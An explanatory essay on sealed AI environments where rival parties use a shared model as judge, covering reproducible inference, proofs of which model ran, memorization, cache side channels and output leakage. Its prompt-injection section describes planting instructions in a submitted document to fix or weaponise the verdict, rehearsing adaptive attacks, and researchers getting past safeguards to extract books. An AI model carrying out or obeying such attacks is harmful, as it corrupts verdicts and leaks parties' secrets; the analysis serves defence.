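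The same question can get different answers because the load on the server varies, according to Thinking Machines, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *11th September 2025* (2025). A server handles several users' requests together as a batch. The batch size affects how the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, split long sums into blocks, and so changes the order of addition. The answer to Alice's question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Engineers used to blame the parallel threads of a graphics processor, which finish in an unpredictable order. Servers that run on ordinary processors or on Google's TPU chips have the same problem.

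### Making the model repeatable

Thinking Machines replaced the kernels for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, built on this work to offer deterministic inference.

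Fixing the order of addition slows the computation, because the kernels can no longer use the fastest way to split up each batch. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) puts the overhead at about 34 percent, without explaining who measured it. A third more computing matters little for one important verdict, and Alice and Bob might avoid even that if their machine handles only their request, since the batch size would then be one on every run. They would still have to agree on the kernels and the type of processor, because a change in either can alter the order of addition.

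Integer arithmetic avoids the problem because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order. The integer versions of models that Solberg built for cryptographic proofs are therefore also repeatable. They lose a little accuracy on standard tests. For two Qwen3 models, the integer versions scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

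A repeatable answer can be wrong every time, but determinism makes disputes between rivals easier to settle. If a second run with the same model, inputs and settings gives a different answer, the rivals know something was changed or broken.

### When randomness is acceptable

An ideal trusted third party may make random choices, so Alice and Bob could define F as a draw from the model's probabilities. If the model gives "first" a probability of 90 percent, the environment would return "first" nine times in ten. This is a valid randomised functionality, provided nobody can influence or repeat the draw. If Bob could secretly rerun the model 20 times, he would have about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one "second", and could present that run as the only one.

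Variation caused by server load doesn't meet this condition, because nobody has specified how likely each answer should be and the host has some control over the load.

A better source of randomness is a seed that the host cannot choose. Solberg's system derives the seed from a random number that the client supplies. The software in effect lays the candidate tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and the seed picks a point on the line. Two rivals could each submit a random string with their document, and the environment could combine the strings with an exclusive or. The result is random if at least one of the strings is, and neither party can steer it without seeing the other's string.

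The host must not contribute a random number that it can keep changing, because it could try several and keep the reply it likes best. *FlashProve-Next* lets the host contribute a random number and lists this attack among the things it doesn't prevent.

### Checking which model ran

Someone who sends a prompt to a server can't tell from the reply which model wrote it. *FlashProve-Next* lists several ways for a provider to save money unnoticed, such as using a smaller model, storing the weights in fewer bits, skipping layers, dropping part of the input or reusing an old reply. When the parties are rivals, a dishonest host may be more interested in changing one verdict than in saving money, and a single changed verdict is much harder to catch.

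The most direct check is for an auditor who has the weights, the full input and the seed to rerun the model on a random sample of replies. Honest runs will differ slightly unless the server is deterministic, so methods such as TOPLOC check whether the model's internal values differ by more than rounding could cause. If a host tampers with a fraction σ of its replies and the auditor recomputes k of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. With 60 checks, this is 95 percent if the host tampers with one reply in 20, but only 6 percent if it tampers with one in 1,000.

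Recomputing a sample can therefore deter a company that cuts corners on many runs, but not a host that wants to alter a single answer. The auditor also has to read both parties' secrets, and so becomes another trusted third party. Alice and Bob could instead send their inputs to two protected machines with different hosts and compare the answers. This covers every run and needs no human reader, but unless inference is deterministic, the answers could differ even when neither host has tampered with them.

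*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method between recomputation and a full proof. The host commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals the values and weights along a path through the network for the client to check. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM, an older cryptographic system, took 388 seconds to prove a run of a model with 7 billion weights. The lighter method is faster because its guarantee is weaker and depends on different models producing internal values different enough to tell apart. Another drawback is that the client sees some of the weights.

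Attestation adds little overhead and doesn't require anyone to read the inputs. However, *FlashProve-Next* points out that the parties then depend on the chip maker's keys and firmware and on the chip's resistance to side channels.

### FlashProve

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware for this purpose. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, an open-source prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a given reply. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

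The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one exact set of weights without revealing them. According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), the commitment takes about 39 minutes to make and covers roughly 16 million requests. For each request, the provider then produces a proof of about 19 megabytes, which a client can check in 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor.

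Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for any one token. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that, on a single H100 graphics processor, the system handled 111 tokens per second when it proved 24 requests together and 17 when it proved one at a time. At the slower rate, a request of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens, takes about a minute. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only previous system to prove a run of this model needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Proving still takes 70 to 95 times as much processor time as running the model, which would be a serious expense for a public chatbot but not for an occasional verdict between companies.

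The restrictions on what FlashProve proves are a bigger problem for Alice and Bob. Its limit of 1,024 tokens is only about 800 words of English, and by default it proves a single token, so the proof doesn't cover any reasoning that led to the verdict. Solberg adds that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and that if a host cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply.

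FlashProve also uses an integer version of the model. The most likely token in this version differed from that in the 16-bit version at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. If a provider normally serves the 16-bit version, its proof would therefore apply to a different model. Alice and Bob can avoid this mismatch by agreeing on the integer version from the start, which would also make their answer repeatable.

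Anthropic's team proved the security of the protocol in Lean and wrote a slow reference verifier in the same language, which gave the same result as the fast one on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly. Nobody has formally verified the program that produces the proofs. A bug in that program shouldn't lead a sound verifier to accept a false claim, but it could leak information about the weights.

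*FlashProve-Next* does without the integer version by checking random samples of the computation that the provider ran. At the default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. This is adequate for catching a switch to a cheaper model, which makes nearly the whole computation wrong, but not for catching a change to a single word when the result depends on that word. If the word comes at the end of a thousand tokens of reasoning, a random sample of 105 tokens would include it only about one time in ten.

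Secret inputs also make it difficult for Alice to check a proof from *FlashProve-Next* or Solberg's system. The verifier needs the request as well as the reply, and the request includes Bob's document, which she isn't allowed to see. The verifier could run inside an enclave and release only the word "valid", but then Alice would be trusting hardware again.

| Method | What the checker needs | What the check relies on | Main weakness for rivals |
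|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing a sample | Weights, full input and seed | An honest auditor | Likely to miss one altered verdict |
| Attestation | The chip's signature and the expected software | The chip and its maker | Fails if someone breaks the chip |
| Cryptographic proof | Commitment to the weights, request and reply | Cryptography and a correct verifier | Short inputs, or tolerance of small changes |

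A valid proof of which model ran is not evidence that the model's answer is right. If FlashProve had produced a valid proof for each of the 1,000 verdicts in the graph-coloring test, 650 of those verdicts would still have been wrong.

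## Stopping one party's input from changing the task

Even if Bob plants a sentence in his document to steer the verdict, a proof that the agreed model ran on the agreed prompt remains valid. In a cryptographic protocol secure against malicious parties, his input can't change which function is computed. For example, when two companies use such a protocol to count the age groups they both target, each bit enters the circuit at a fixed place. A company can submit a false bit, but the circuit will still perform the same calculation.

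A model receives the prompt and both parties' documents as a single sequence of tokens. Only its training makes it tend to follow some sentences as instructions and treat others as data. In a prompt injection, it follows instructions in text that a party supplied as data.

### A business plan with an instruction in it

Suppose Alice and Bob ask which of their business plans is the riskier investment, and the environment may release only "first" (Alice's) or "second" (Bob's). Bob's sales forecasts include an instruction to name Alice's plan. If the model complies, it answers "first" whatever the plans contain. The environment has then computed a constant instead of F, even though it ran the right model and released a permitted word.

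Correctness has failed, but Alice's secrets are safe because an answer that never varies reveals nothing about her plan. Bob could instead write a sentence asking whether Alice intends to expand into his home market. The one-word output would then answer that question, and privacy would fail too. The output constraint still limits him to one bit per run, but it doesn't control what the bit is about. If the environment released free text, he could ask for the plan itself.

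An injected instruction also gets around the ideal-world rule that a dishonest party must choose a false input without seeing the other party's input. The model can see Alice's plan when it follows Bob's instruction, so what it compares on Bob's behalf can depend on her plan, like the dishonest bid in Lindell's auction example.

In the audit that Shumailov and colleagues propose, the yes-or-no answer protects the company's secrets, but the company is the party with a reason to cheat. If it stores passwords carelessly, it could leave a comment in its code that leads the model to answer NO. The filter would let that answer through, and the regulator couldn't tell it from an honest NO.

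### Restricting what a party can submit

A strict input format gives the strongest guarantee, since a 32-bit integer is too small to contain a sentence. Shumailov and colleagues suggest defining the permitted inputs with regular languages, patterns that a simple program can check one character at a time. A pattern can limit an input to "a whole number below 1,000" or "one of these five age groups". But a pattern loose enough to allow any business plan will also allow one that contains instructions to the model.

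Alice and Bob could each submit 30 numbers, such as debt and cash reserves, instead of their plans. This would prevent either of them from giving the model instructions, but an ordinary program or MPC could then do the comparison without the model. Parties who want a model's judgment therefore also need other defences.

### Training and filtering

Developers train models to rank instructions by source, so that the operator's prompt outranks the user's message and both outrank text that a tool returns. OpenAI tests this ranking with GPT-Red, a model it trained to generate attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. Indirect attacks, which are hidden in material that a tool returns, succeeded 3.77 percent of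 the time. The two kinds of attack also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove that Bob's plan would be safer in a user's message than in a file.

The ranking can help only if the task and the documents arrive in separate messages. The millionaires' prompt in the TCME proposal has blanks for the parties' data, so the instruction and data share one message. This is harmless for integers but a poor choice for whole documents. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses spotlighting to set untrusted text apart. Like training, spotlighting makes the model less likely to follow instructions in that text but doesn't rule this out.

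A filter examines the documents before the model acts on them. If it rejects Bob's file, the run ends without a verdict. This is a much smaller failure than a false verdict, because even the ideal world lets a malicious party refuse to take part. However, the filter can harm honest parties by rejecting their files by mistake. For example, a security company's business plan might quote an injected instruction to explain what its product does. *BASIS* (2026) therefore distinguishes text that contains an injection from text that would divert the model, and separately measures how often a filter blocks injections that would have had no effect.

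Other filters cut out the suspicious passage and keep the rest. *MINE* (2026) does this for questions about documents, which is closer to Alice and Bob's task than most published tests. The attacker in its tests knew the algorithm and all its settings, and planted two passages on the document's topic, one at each end. The attack succeeded 4.76 percent of the time on one set of questions and 23.20 percent on a harder one, while the model answered 85.45 and 65.13 percent of the questions correctly, the highest accuracies of any defence in the comparison. Answers about clean documents took 0.52 and 0.78 seconds on average, so speed isn't an obstacle. But a filter that deletes what it considers irrelevant may also remove an honest paragraph that would have changed the verdict.

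Defences tested only against fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) explains that a fixed benchmark tries each injection exactly as written, whereas a real attacker can revise it until it works. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with injections that a program tailored to each agent and defence. One of them, a filter called PIGuard, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0 percent of the tailored attacks succeeded. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) repeated the comparison on a model with 4 billion weights. The defences that had done best against fixed attacks, including PIGuard, let through up to 50.0 percent of adaptive ones.

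### Fixing the steps before anyone's data arrives

In CaMeL, a 2025 design for AI agents, one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. Another model, which can't use any tools, reads the untrusted data and supplies values for the program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and blocks any step that breaks a rule, such as mailing a confidential file to an address found in an incoming message. An instruction hidden in the data can't add a step, because the program is written before the data arrives. These protections don't depend on a model detecting the attack. But because the program is fixed in advance, the agent can't easily change its plan when the data calls for a different one.

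The guarantee depends on the quality of the rules and the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes writing the programs in a restricted form of Python, because some Python features make it hard to check in advance where information can flow. Microsoft's FIDES also controls information flow, and PYMNTS describes its protection against indirect injection as deterministic. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether CaMeL and similar designs would withstand a strong attacker who adapts to them. It proposes a test based on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark with 629 security cases.

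The larger difficulty for Alice and Bob is that these designs protect an agent's actions, and the only action in their case is releasing the verdict. A rule can restrict the verdict to "first" or "second", but the model still chooses between them after reading Bob's plan, and an instruction in the plan can influence that choice.

It would help to have the model read each plan in a separate run and give it a risk score from 1 to 100, and then have a fixed program compare the scores. An instruction in Bob's plan could still lower Bob's score, but it couldn't make the model reveal anything about Alice's plan or base one score on the other, because the model would never see both plans in the same run. This restores privacy and independence but not correctness, since a risky plan may still get a score of 1. It also works only for questions that the parties can divide. To judge whether two manuscripts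 contain the same idea, a model has to see both, or at least a summary of each, and a summary is free text that can pass on an instruction from the manuscript.

### Measured rates in 2026

Most published figures on prompt injection are for agents, where an attack succeeds if the model does something harmful, such as sending private data to the attacker. Anthropic's are the most detailed. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic gave results for four settings and for repeated attempts. OpenAI gave one score against known attacks, and Google published nothing on prompt injection.

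Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Its attacks come from public contests such as the one that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models and used them in 37 scenarios. An attacker had a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0 percent chance with 15. With 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2 percent against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 percent against most of the others.

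These rates depend on which attacks are tested. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts, while the September card reports 4.8 percent. The later results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and an older model answered some of the requests.

For a harsher test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same scenarios used in the evaluation. The table shows the results for coding and for operating a computer through its screen, and the results of a browsing test that used attacks first developed against an older Claude model. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

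| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 200 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The coding figures reflect an older model more than Fable 5.1. A separate filter for cybersecurity topics diverted about 64 percent of the requests in the stronger test to Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on a request that Opus 4.8 answered. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a breach. If those requests were independent trials, they would support a breach rate of at most about 0.1 percent, but the diverted requests may have contained the more dangerous attacks. The diversion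 itself is also a problem for Alice and Bob, because they agreed on one model, and a service that substitutes another for certain inputs no longer computes the same F.

Average rates can hide large differences between tasks. VentureBeat reported that a single prompt-injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8 percent of the time in a computer-use test without safeguards. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the reported rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 percent. Evidently, every attempt failed in some scenarios, while attempts succeeded easily in others. In a coding test, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts. Alice and Bob therefore need a rate for their own prompt and type of document, which no system card can provide.

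A newer or larger model is not necessarily safer. In the stronger coding test without safeguards, 90.93 percent of attempts succeeded against Opus 5, but only 19.47 percent succeeded against Sonnet 5, a smaller class of model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic reported this quietly under a reassuring headline. Anthropic's more recent *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test.

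*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) used Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker. The same model was also the most robust defender, resisting 87 percent of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times and 66 percent at the largest budget.

It is unclear whether a model acting as a judge would resist attacks better or worse than these agents. The judge has no tools to misuse and reads far less untrusted material, but an attack succeeds if it gets the judge to choose one harmless-looking word over another. An attack on an agent has to cause a visibly harmful action, and training a model to refuse such actions may not help a judge resist attacks.

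### Open weights and rehearsal

In a TCME, Bob has advantages that most real attackers lack. Anthropic calls its tests with the trained attacker deliberately permissive, because real attackers seldom know the system they are attacking and risk detection if they try repeatedly. Bob helped choose the model and the prompt, so he knows the setup exactly. If the weights are public, he can also run the same setup privately, with invented plans in place of Alice's, and refine his document for as long as he likes. The number of scenarios the attacker broke at least once is therefore a better guide to Bob's chances than the success rate of a single attempt, even though he submits only once. Deterministic inference makes his practice runs more reliable, but he still has to guess what Alice will submit.

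Shumailov and colleagues warn that such offline preparation means open models "may not be preferred", even though full attestation in a TEE practically requires them. But keeping the weights secret removes only part of the danger. The adaptive attackers in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* revised their injections by watching what the defended system did, without seeing inside the model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* likewise assumes an attacker who knows the defence and learns from the model's replies. If Bob can buy access to the same closed model, he can practise his attack on it, though more slowly and at the risk that the provider notices. A system like FlashProve could show that a closed model ran while keeping its weights secret, but Alice would then have to trust the developer not to have put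 a back door in the model.

The parties could choose a model that neither of them can query before the run. That would prevent Bob from rehearsing attacks, but it would also prevent the extensive private testing that Schneier recommends, because Alice checks a model's accuracy by querying it, just as Bob looks for its weaknesses. As a compromise, a neutral evaluator could test the model on the agreed prompt, including with adaptive attacks, and give both parties only the results.

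Requiring two different models to agree would also make Bob's task harder. If he could mislead each model 13 percent of the time, and the failures were independent, he would mislead both 1.7 percent of the time. If he misled only one, the models would disagree and the parties would have no verdict. But the failures are unlikely to be independent. Gray Swan easily found 1,804 attacks that transferred well between models, and Bob could practice his attacks on both models at once.

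Whatever defences the parties choose, if a sentence in Bob's plan turns the verdict against Alice, she never sees it, because the environment shows her only the answer and then erases the run. The parties could record a cryptographic fingerprint of each file beforehand and agree that an outside arbiter may inspect the files if either of them disputes the result. The arbiter would see both secrets, but only in a dispute, and the risk of having his whole plan read might deter Bob from planting such a sentence.

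## Making sure the model keeps nothing

Shumailov and colleagues require the model to be stateless, but Alice's business plan could remain in at least five places after the verdict. The environment doesn't need to keep a copy for disputes if Alice and Bob keep their own files and let an arbiter inspect them.

| Where the plan could remain | Who could obtain it later | What would show that it is gone |
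|---|---|---|
| The weights, if someone trains a model on the plan | Anyone who can query that model | The weights have the same digital fingerprint before and after the run |
| Conversation memory, the notes an assistant keeps between sessions | The next user of the same assistant | The attested software has nowhere to save notes |
| The key-value cache, which stores processed prompts | The host, or other users who time their own requests | Caching is off, or timing tests find no trace of the run |
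| Logs | The host's staff, an intruder or a court | The attested software writes nothing to disk and has no other way to send data out |
| The memory of the accelerator, the chip that runs the model | The host, or the next program on that chip | The parties witness a power cut, or the hardware attests to an erasure |

These checks only cover copies that the parties know about. The host could copy Alice's plan before erasing it, and the weights, cache and memory would all still pass. So the parties also have to control where the data can go during the run, which is the purpose of a TCME's fixed information flow.

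### How training data gets into the weights

Running a model doesn't change its weights, so it can process Alice's plan any number of times without memorizing any of it. Training changes the weights in small steps that make the training text more probable. Most of what a model learns this way is common to many texts, but some of it is specific to a single text.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg et al., 2026) distinguishes memorization from extraction. A model has memorized a training text if it gives that text an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the text, which can't be done for everything a model has memorized.

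Researchers used only prompts to extract training text word for word from GPT-2 in 2021 and from a commercial chat model in 2023, as Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) recount in *TRAP*. The text included contact details. Later models have reproduced far longer texts. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover eleven copyrighted books from four commercial models through ordinary developer access. They recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They first had to get around the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1.

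Ahmed and colleagues recovered 10 percent of a book or less in most of their experiments. They notified the four developers in September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. Three months later, the method still worked on some of the systems.

How well a model memorizes a famous novel is a poor guide to how well it memorizes an obscure document. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages it had trained on. Given the start of a passage, the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in 0.74 percent of cases. It reproduced the next 10 tokens in 7.54 percent of cases, but it also did so for about 1.8 percent of comparable passages written after its training ended. It can't have memorized those, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization at 10 tokens was good guessing.

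For this reason, a short match is weak evidence that a model trained on someone's text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) rejects a claim that fine-tuned models can reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a book. The study behind the claim counted matches of only five words, whereas researchers normally require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Its prompts also contained detailed plot summaries, which may have supplied some of the wording.

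Failing to extract a text from a model also doesn't show that the model hasn't memorized it. By Cooper and colleagues' measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent could be extracted word for word within 100,000 queries. A passage can count as memorized even if the chance of a model producing it in one query is only 10⁻²¹. At a thousand queries per second, it would take almost seven times the age of the universe to have a 95 percent chance of seeing that passage. If Alice suspects that the host trained a model on her plan, she may be able to prove it by extracting a long passage, but the host can't prove that it didn't by showing that nobody has extracted one.

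### Fine-tuning on private data

Alice's plan is most likely to enter a model through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialized set of texts. The host might save requests and fine-tune the model on them. Alice might also fine-tune the judge on her past deals to make it better at assessing risk. If Bob then received a copy to test, he could try to extract those deals from it.

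How much fine-tuning data an attacker can extract from a model depends strongly on how often the data was repeated. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, put email addresses and phone numbers into the fine-tuning data of four small models, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. They then tested an attacker who could query the model and knew the text before each address or number. With Llama 3.2 1B, the attacker recovered 16.4 percent of the items that appeared five times, 64.4 percent of those that appeared ten times and 94.7 percent of those that appeared 20 times. With Gemma 3 1B, the attacker recovered almost none of the items that appeared ten times and 61.7 percent of those that appeared 50 times.

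Repetition mattered less in real hospital records. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) found that it explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often a model output the names of patients and other people. Noor and colleagues had repeated similar items on purpose, whereas these names occurred naturally in very different contexts, and training did little to make the model learn some of those contexts.

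Szep and colleagues focused on names that appear only in a model's input documents, not in the answers it is trained to give. Fine-tuning increased leakage of these names too, though not by much in a small Llama model. Given the preceding text and a name's first letter, the model completed 25 names before fine-tuning and 91 after, but both totals came from only 15 different names.

Stopping training early reduces memorization. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that models keep memorizing long after they stop improving on new text. But even a model stopped when it performs best on new text retains some rare, unpredictable details from otherwise ordinary documents, and trade secrets are often details of this kind.

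Differential privacy gives stronger protection by limiting how much any one training example can change the weights and adding random noise. With this protection in place, Noor and colleagues extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts. But Llama's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 78.8 to 47.4 percent. Guessing scores about a third on that test.

*TRAP* proposes a method that needs less computation. It trains a reference model on half of the data and the main model on the other half, and penalizes the main model whenever it predicts a word much better than the reference does. This brought memorization close to the level of a model that had never seen the data, with little loss of ability, but it gives no mathematical guarantee. If Alice and Bob need only one verdict, they can avoid the problem by not training the model on the plans.

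### What the model already knew

Freezing the weights doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Suppose the training data included news reports about one of Alice's products failing. The model might recognize her company from the plan and judge the plan riskier because of that failure, whereas an ideal trusted third party would use only the inputs that the parties submit.

Shumailov and colleagues argue that a sealed model has no data beyond what its users supply, and so can't identify a user or discriminate against one. It's true that the model has no data from earlier runs, but it can still retain information from its training data. Alice and Bob could test whether this affects the output by submitting the same plan under its real name and under invented ones. They could also choose a model whose training ended before anyone wrote the plans, so that it can't have memorized them,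 though its training data could still include information about the companies.

### Caches shared between users

When a model processes a prompt, it computes numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. This takes a lot of computation, so many servers save the numbers in a key-value cache. If a later request starts with the same text, the server reuses them and replies sooner.

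According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), serving programs look up these entries by the tokens alone, without recording who sent them. If customers share a cache, one customer can therefore infer from a fast reply that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. This breaches statelessness even though the weights never change and the replies never mention the other customer.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They detected caching at eight, and seven of those shared the cache among all customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that converts text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. After Gu and colleagues reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organizations or correcting their documentation.

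Anyone with an ordinary account could run the attack, but it could only confirm a guess about how a prompt began. Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct anyone's prompt word by word. They warn that reconstruction may be easier for standard templates in which only the personal details vary, as in a TCME prompt with blanks for each party's data.

Caching can also change results. In the OpenAI model that Gu and colleagues tested, replies that appeared to use the cache differed slightly from the others, perhaps because the cache stored numbers with less precision. Such small differences could decide a near-tie between the answers "first" and "second", so an earlier request could affect a later verdict.

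Providers now separate their customers more carefully. Anthropic promises in its *Prompt caching* guide that different organizations never share a cache. Its cache entries last five minutes or one hour, and the clock restarts each time a request uses them. OpenAI keeps entries for at least 30 minutes by default on its newer models. Customers can pay for at least 12 hours, but OpenAI warns that this "does not set a deletion deadline". These lifetimes are how long customers can count on cheaper requests, whereas Alice needs a time by which her data will certainly be gone. On the newer OpenAI models, she and Bob could instead set their request to write nothing to the cache.

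Isolating customers from each other may also fail to protect Alice and Bob from each other, because the provider will treat them as a single customer if they rent a model through one joint account. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) points out that isolation between customers ends at the account, although teams or sessions within an account may also need protection from each other. OpenAI suggests giving each end user a separate cache key, which helps prevent users from probing each other's prompts.

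Full isolation slows responses somewhat. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that giving each user a private cache lengthened the wait for the first token by 2.3 to 8.9 percent for a model with 13 billion weights and by 8.3 to 38.9 percent for one with 70 billion. This delay matters to a company serving millions of people, but it matters little to Alice and Bob, who need only one verdict.

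### Resetting the machine

Alice and Bob could combine several remedies on a machine of their own. The software would have no operation that changes the weights. Each run would start from the same attested software with an empty cache. Each plan would get a fresh session if the task allowed the model to read the plans separately. After the verdict, the machine would erase its working memory and restart.

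The sealed chip that Shumailov and colleagues imagine would prevent data from being kept in any of the five places in the table. The model's weights are part of the circuit, so no later training can alter them. A hardware erasure procedure or a power cut clears the cache and the working memory, and the chip has no permanent storage for logs or notes about a user.

Existing graphics processors have weaker memory protection, so someone has to switch them off and on between runs. Alice and Bob can watch this if they are in the room, but if they use a distant data center, they have to rely on the operator or on attestation.

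### Forgetting as a promise

Erasure also has economic value, because people reveal more to someone who is certain to forget. *Conditional Recall*, a paper from October 2025, studies this using game theory, with a hypothetical pill that lets a player erase chosen memories. Game theory usually assumes that players remember everything they have seen and done.

In one example, a shopkeeper meets the same customer on two days. The most the customer would pay is the same on both days and is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. A shopkeeper who remembers the first day will raise the price after a sale. The customer foresees this and sometimes refuses a price they would otherwise accept. The shopkeeper's best plan is to charge 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 on the second day if the customer bought and 0.3 if not. This earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. A shopkeeper who is sure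 to forget the customer overnight can charge 0.5 on both days and earn an average of 0.5 in total.

The pill would also solve Arrow's problem of selling an idea that the buyer has to see first. The buyer pays a deposit and inspects the idea, then either keeps it or takes the pill and gets the deposit back. Since people can't take such a pill, the paper suggests that they send AI agents into a TEE, as in an NDAI agreement.

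The argument depends on several assumptions about forgetting:

- The other players can see that the player took the pill.
- The player can never recover what the pill erased.
- The player remembers having taken it.
- Each player can take it only once.

A hidden copy would break the assumption that a model's forgetting is permanent, and *Conditional Recall* relies on the TEE to prevent such copies. Attestation would have to replace watching a person swallow a pill that makes them forget. The agent's owner must also learn nothing from the agent except the decision, though even a refusal to buy reveals something that the owner will remember.

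The player is assumed to remember taking the pill, and a TCME similarly benefits from a record that each run took place. Without one, it couldn't enforce the agreed limit on the number of runs, so the environment should keep a counter outside the model. If the parties want an arbiter, the environment should also keep a fingerprint of each file, computed from the file and a long random number known only to the file's owner. If the fingerprint were computed from the file alone, anyone who obtained the fingerprint of a 32-bit fortune could find the fortune by trying all 4.3 billion possibilities.

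## Limiting what the answer and its timing reveal

Alice and Bob keep the verdict even after the environment erases its memory, and each can infer something about the other's secret from it. The ideal third party, which lets each party learn only what the output of F implies, is a better guide here than the standard Shumailov and colleagues set. They ask that no party learn anything about an honest party's data, and no useful answer can meet that standard if it is taken literally.

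The parties control the permitted leakage by choosing F and deciding how often to run it. The environment has to prevent any other leakage. For example, if Alice can tell from a slow reply that the two business plans were hard to distinguish, she has learned something that was not in F's output.

### How much an answer can carry

An answer with N permitted values carries at most log₂ N bits, and each bit can halve the number of possibilities.

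| Permitted answer | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| A number from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| A 32-bit number | 4.3 billion | 32 bits |
| 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | About 3,300 bits |

The 200 tokens could encode about 100 fortunes of 32 bits each. A malicious model could use that full capacity, but an honest one reveals far less, since most token sequences are gibberish and a sensible reply depends on only part of the input.

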